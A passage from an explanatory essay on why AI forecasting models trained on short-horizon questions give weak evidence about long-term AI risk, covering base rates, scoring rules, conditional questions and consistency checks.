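The lower number might only reflect the training questions. In the previous Metaculus tournament, which had questions like those in Mantic's test, only 18.8 percent of the events happened. Answering 18.8 percent every time would have earned 22.3 points, almost half of the trained model's score. A model trained on such questions learns that most things people ask about don't happen by the deadline, which is useful for forecasting news but isn't evidence about AI.

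The time scale is another difficulty, because half of AlphaBet's training forecasts were for events no more than about eight days away. Training on several dates per event helped most with forecasts more than two weeks ahead. That is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence about forecasts decades ahead.

Short deadlines can also hide large errors about rare events. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, but a model's estimate is 0.1 percent. On a two-month question, the correct forecast is about 0.17 percent and the model's is about 0.017 percent. This error adds roughly two millionths of a point to the model's average penalty, which is too small to notice or to correct through training. By 2100, the same yearly chances give cumulative probabilities of about 52 percent and 7 percent.

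A logarithmic score penalizes errors near zero more heavily, but Mantic found that training with one was less stable. Changing the scoring rule also doesn't fix the lack of outcomes to train on, since there are no past cases of human extinction.

Experience with human forecasters supports the same conclusion. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, argued that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. AI progress has been hard to forecast even over short periods. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. One of his examples is a summer 2026 forecast of only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year.

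Alexander also reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Many questions about AI risk are conditional, such as how likely a catastrophe is if someone builds a superintelligence.

Some of what a model learns from outcomes carries over to other questions. OpenForecaster became better calibrated on science and general-knowledge questions that it hadn't trained on. Its forecasts for 2025 to 2028 also became more consistent on most of the logical checks that Chandak and colleagues ran. But it got worse on one of the simplest checks, which tests whether the chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't add up to 100 percent. Its violations of that rule grew by 46 percent on one measure and 37 percent on another.
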